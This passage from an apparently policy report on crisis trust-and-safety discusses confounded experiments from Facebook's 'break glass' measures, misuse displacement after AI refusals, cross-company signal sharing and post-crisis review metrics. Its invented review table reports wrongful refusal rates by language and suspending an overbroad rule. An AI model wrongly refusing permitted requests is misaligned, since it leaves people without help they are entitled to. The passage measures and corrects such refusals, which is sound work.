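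In the Haifa case, the Oversight Board asked Meta for figures from comparable periods before and after it adopts better detection tools, broken down by language, country and whether the crisis protocol was active. Outsiders could use these figures for a difference-in-differences comparison if Meta introduces the tools in some languages earlier than in others, but only for a before-and-after comparison if it introduces them everywhere at once.

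### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Temporary measures can also distort research on other subjects. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook introduced dozens of emergency changes that staff called "break glass" measures. Some ranked reliable news sources higher in users' feeds and ranked posts that software rated as likely to be false lower. Facebook withdrew some measures after the vote and restored some when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

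*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run on Facebook during the same months. It compared users who had the normal, ranked feed with users who saw posts in chronological order. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that Facebook's ranking reduced misinformation.

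However, Facebook's emergency changes affected the ranking for much of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes cut the share of misinformation in the ranked feed by about a quarter. This estimate is based on a comparison over time, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The experiment still compared the two feeds fairly for those three months, but its result may not apply to the feed Facebook used before or after that period.

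A deployer has the same problem if it tests a new classifier in October and tightens its election rules halfway through the test. It should keep a dated log of every temporary change, with the countries and products affected, and give it to anyone who studies the service. The log would also help the company's staff, who will otherwise include the weeks with emergency measures in next year's baseline.

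### When misuse moves elsewhere

*Displacement* is the movement of misuse to another model, provider or method when one becomes harder to use. Offenders have plenty of alternatives, including models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. If only the newest closed models can do a harmful task, refusing it might delay offenders by about three months. Scam messages and fake rescue pictures don't need the newest models, so offenders can switch immediately.

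Many refused users won't get what they wanted elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a deployer refuses 100 requests for false aid documents, 70 from opportunists and 30 from professional fraudsters. If 20% of the opportunists and 90% of the professionals get the documents elsewhere, 41 succeed and 59 don't. Opportunists are probably less persistent, since many have no experience of fraud and downloading a model takes some effort. The refusals may have prevented less than 59% of the harm, because each professional may steal much more than each opportunist.

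A short delay can be enough when a fake depends on the news. A false picture of a rescue is most useful in the first hours, and someone who spends the evening setting up another model may miss them. The same delay hardly affects a state operation that runs for years.

Deployers can't count requests to other companies' models, but they can look for signs that misuse has moved to them. They could search for published scams that use the same invented charity as a request they refused. They could also check fakes of a disaster for their own watermark. If the fakes remain as common as before but fewer carry the watermark, the people making them have probably moved to other tools or learned to remove it.

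Companies can learn more by sharing what they find. A version of the Haifa video seems to have appeared first on TikTok and then spread to Facebook, Instagram and X. Each company that had to identify the fake for itself lost time. An AI company may have the prompt and the account that made an image, while a social network has the false caption posted with it. Either may lack the evidence to act alone. Ofcom lists information from other services among the signals a company might use to recognise a crisis, and OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a tip from Meta.

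Companies can share image hashes, fraudulent web addresses and the wording of new lures without handing over users' conversations. Sharing can't stop someone from running a downloaded model at home, but it can help social networks find the output. It also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a satirical cartoon as propaganda, every company that trusts the list may remove it. A shared signal should lead to a review, not an automatic ban, and the company that sent it should be able to withdraw it everywhere.

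### What to review afterwards

Ofcom expects companies to analyse their response once a crisis ends, or after 90 days if that comes first, and estimates that this will cost a large service £7,000 to £25,000. They don't have to publish the analysis, but a deployer could publish at least the main figures. The results in this table are invented:

| What to review | How to measure it | Example result and response |
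|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Compare the predicted probability with the outcome, and score it together with earlier forecasts | The forecast gave a 20% chance that scams would double, and they rose by half. Add it to the yearly score |
| Response time | Count the hours from the trigger until each measure works in every language and product | Nine hours in English, 31 in Haitian Creole. Appoint a deputy who speaks Creole |
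| Misuse caught | Read random samples of flagged and unflagged requests | Recall fell from 80% to 70%. Train the classifier on the new lures |
| Wrongful refusals | Read a random sample of refusals in each language | 12% were wrong in English and 35% in Spanish. Suspend the rule in Spanish until it passes new tests |
| Appeals | Record how many succeeded and how long they took | Half the answers came after the aid deadline. Review urgent appeals first |
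| Displacement | Compare regions, and search for refused scams that appeared anyway | A third of the refused charity appeals turned up online. Send their wording to other companies |
| Ending on time | Compare the planned end date with the actual one in every product | The app was on time, but the API was six days late. Control both with one switch |
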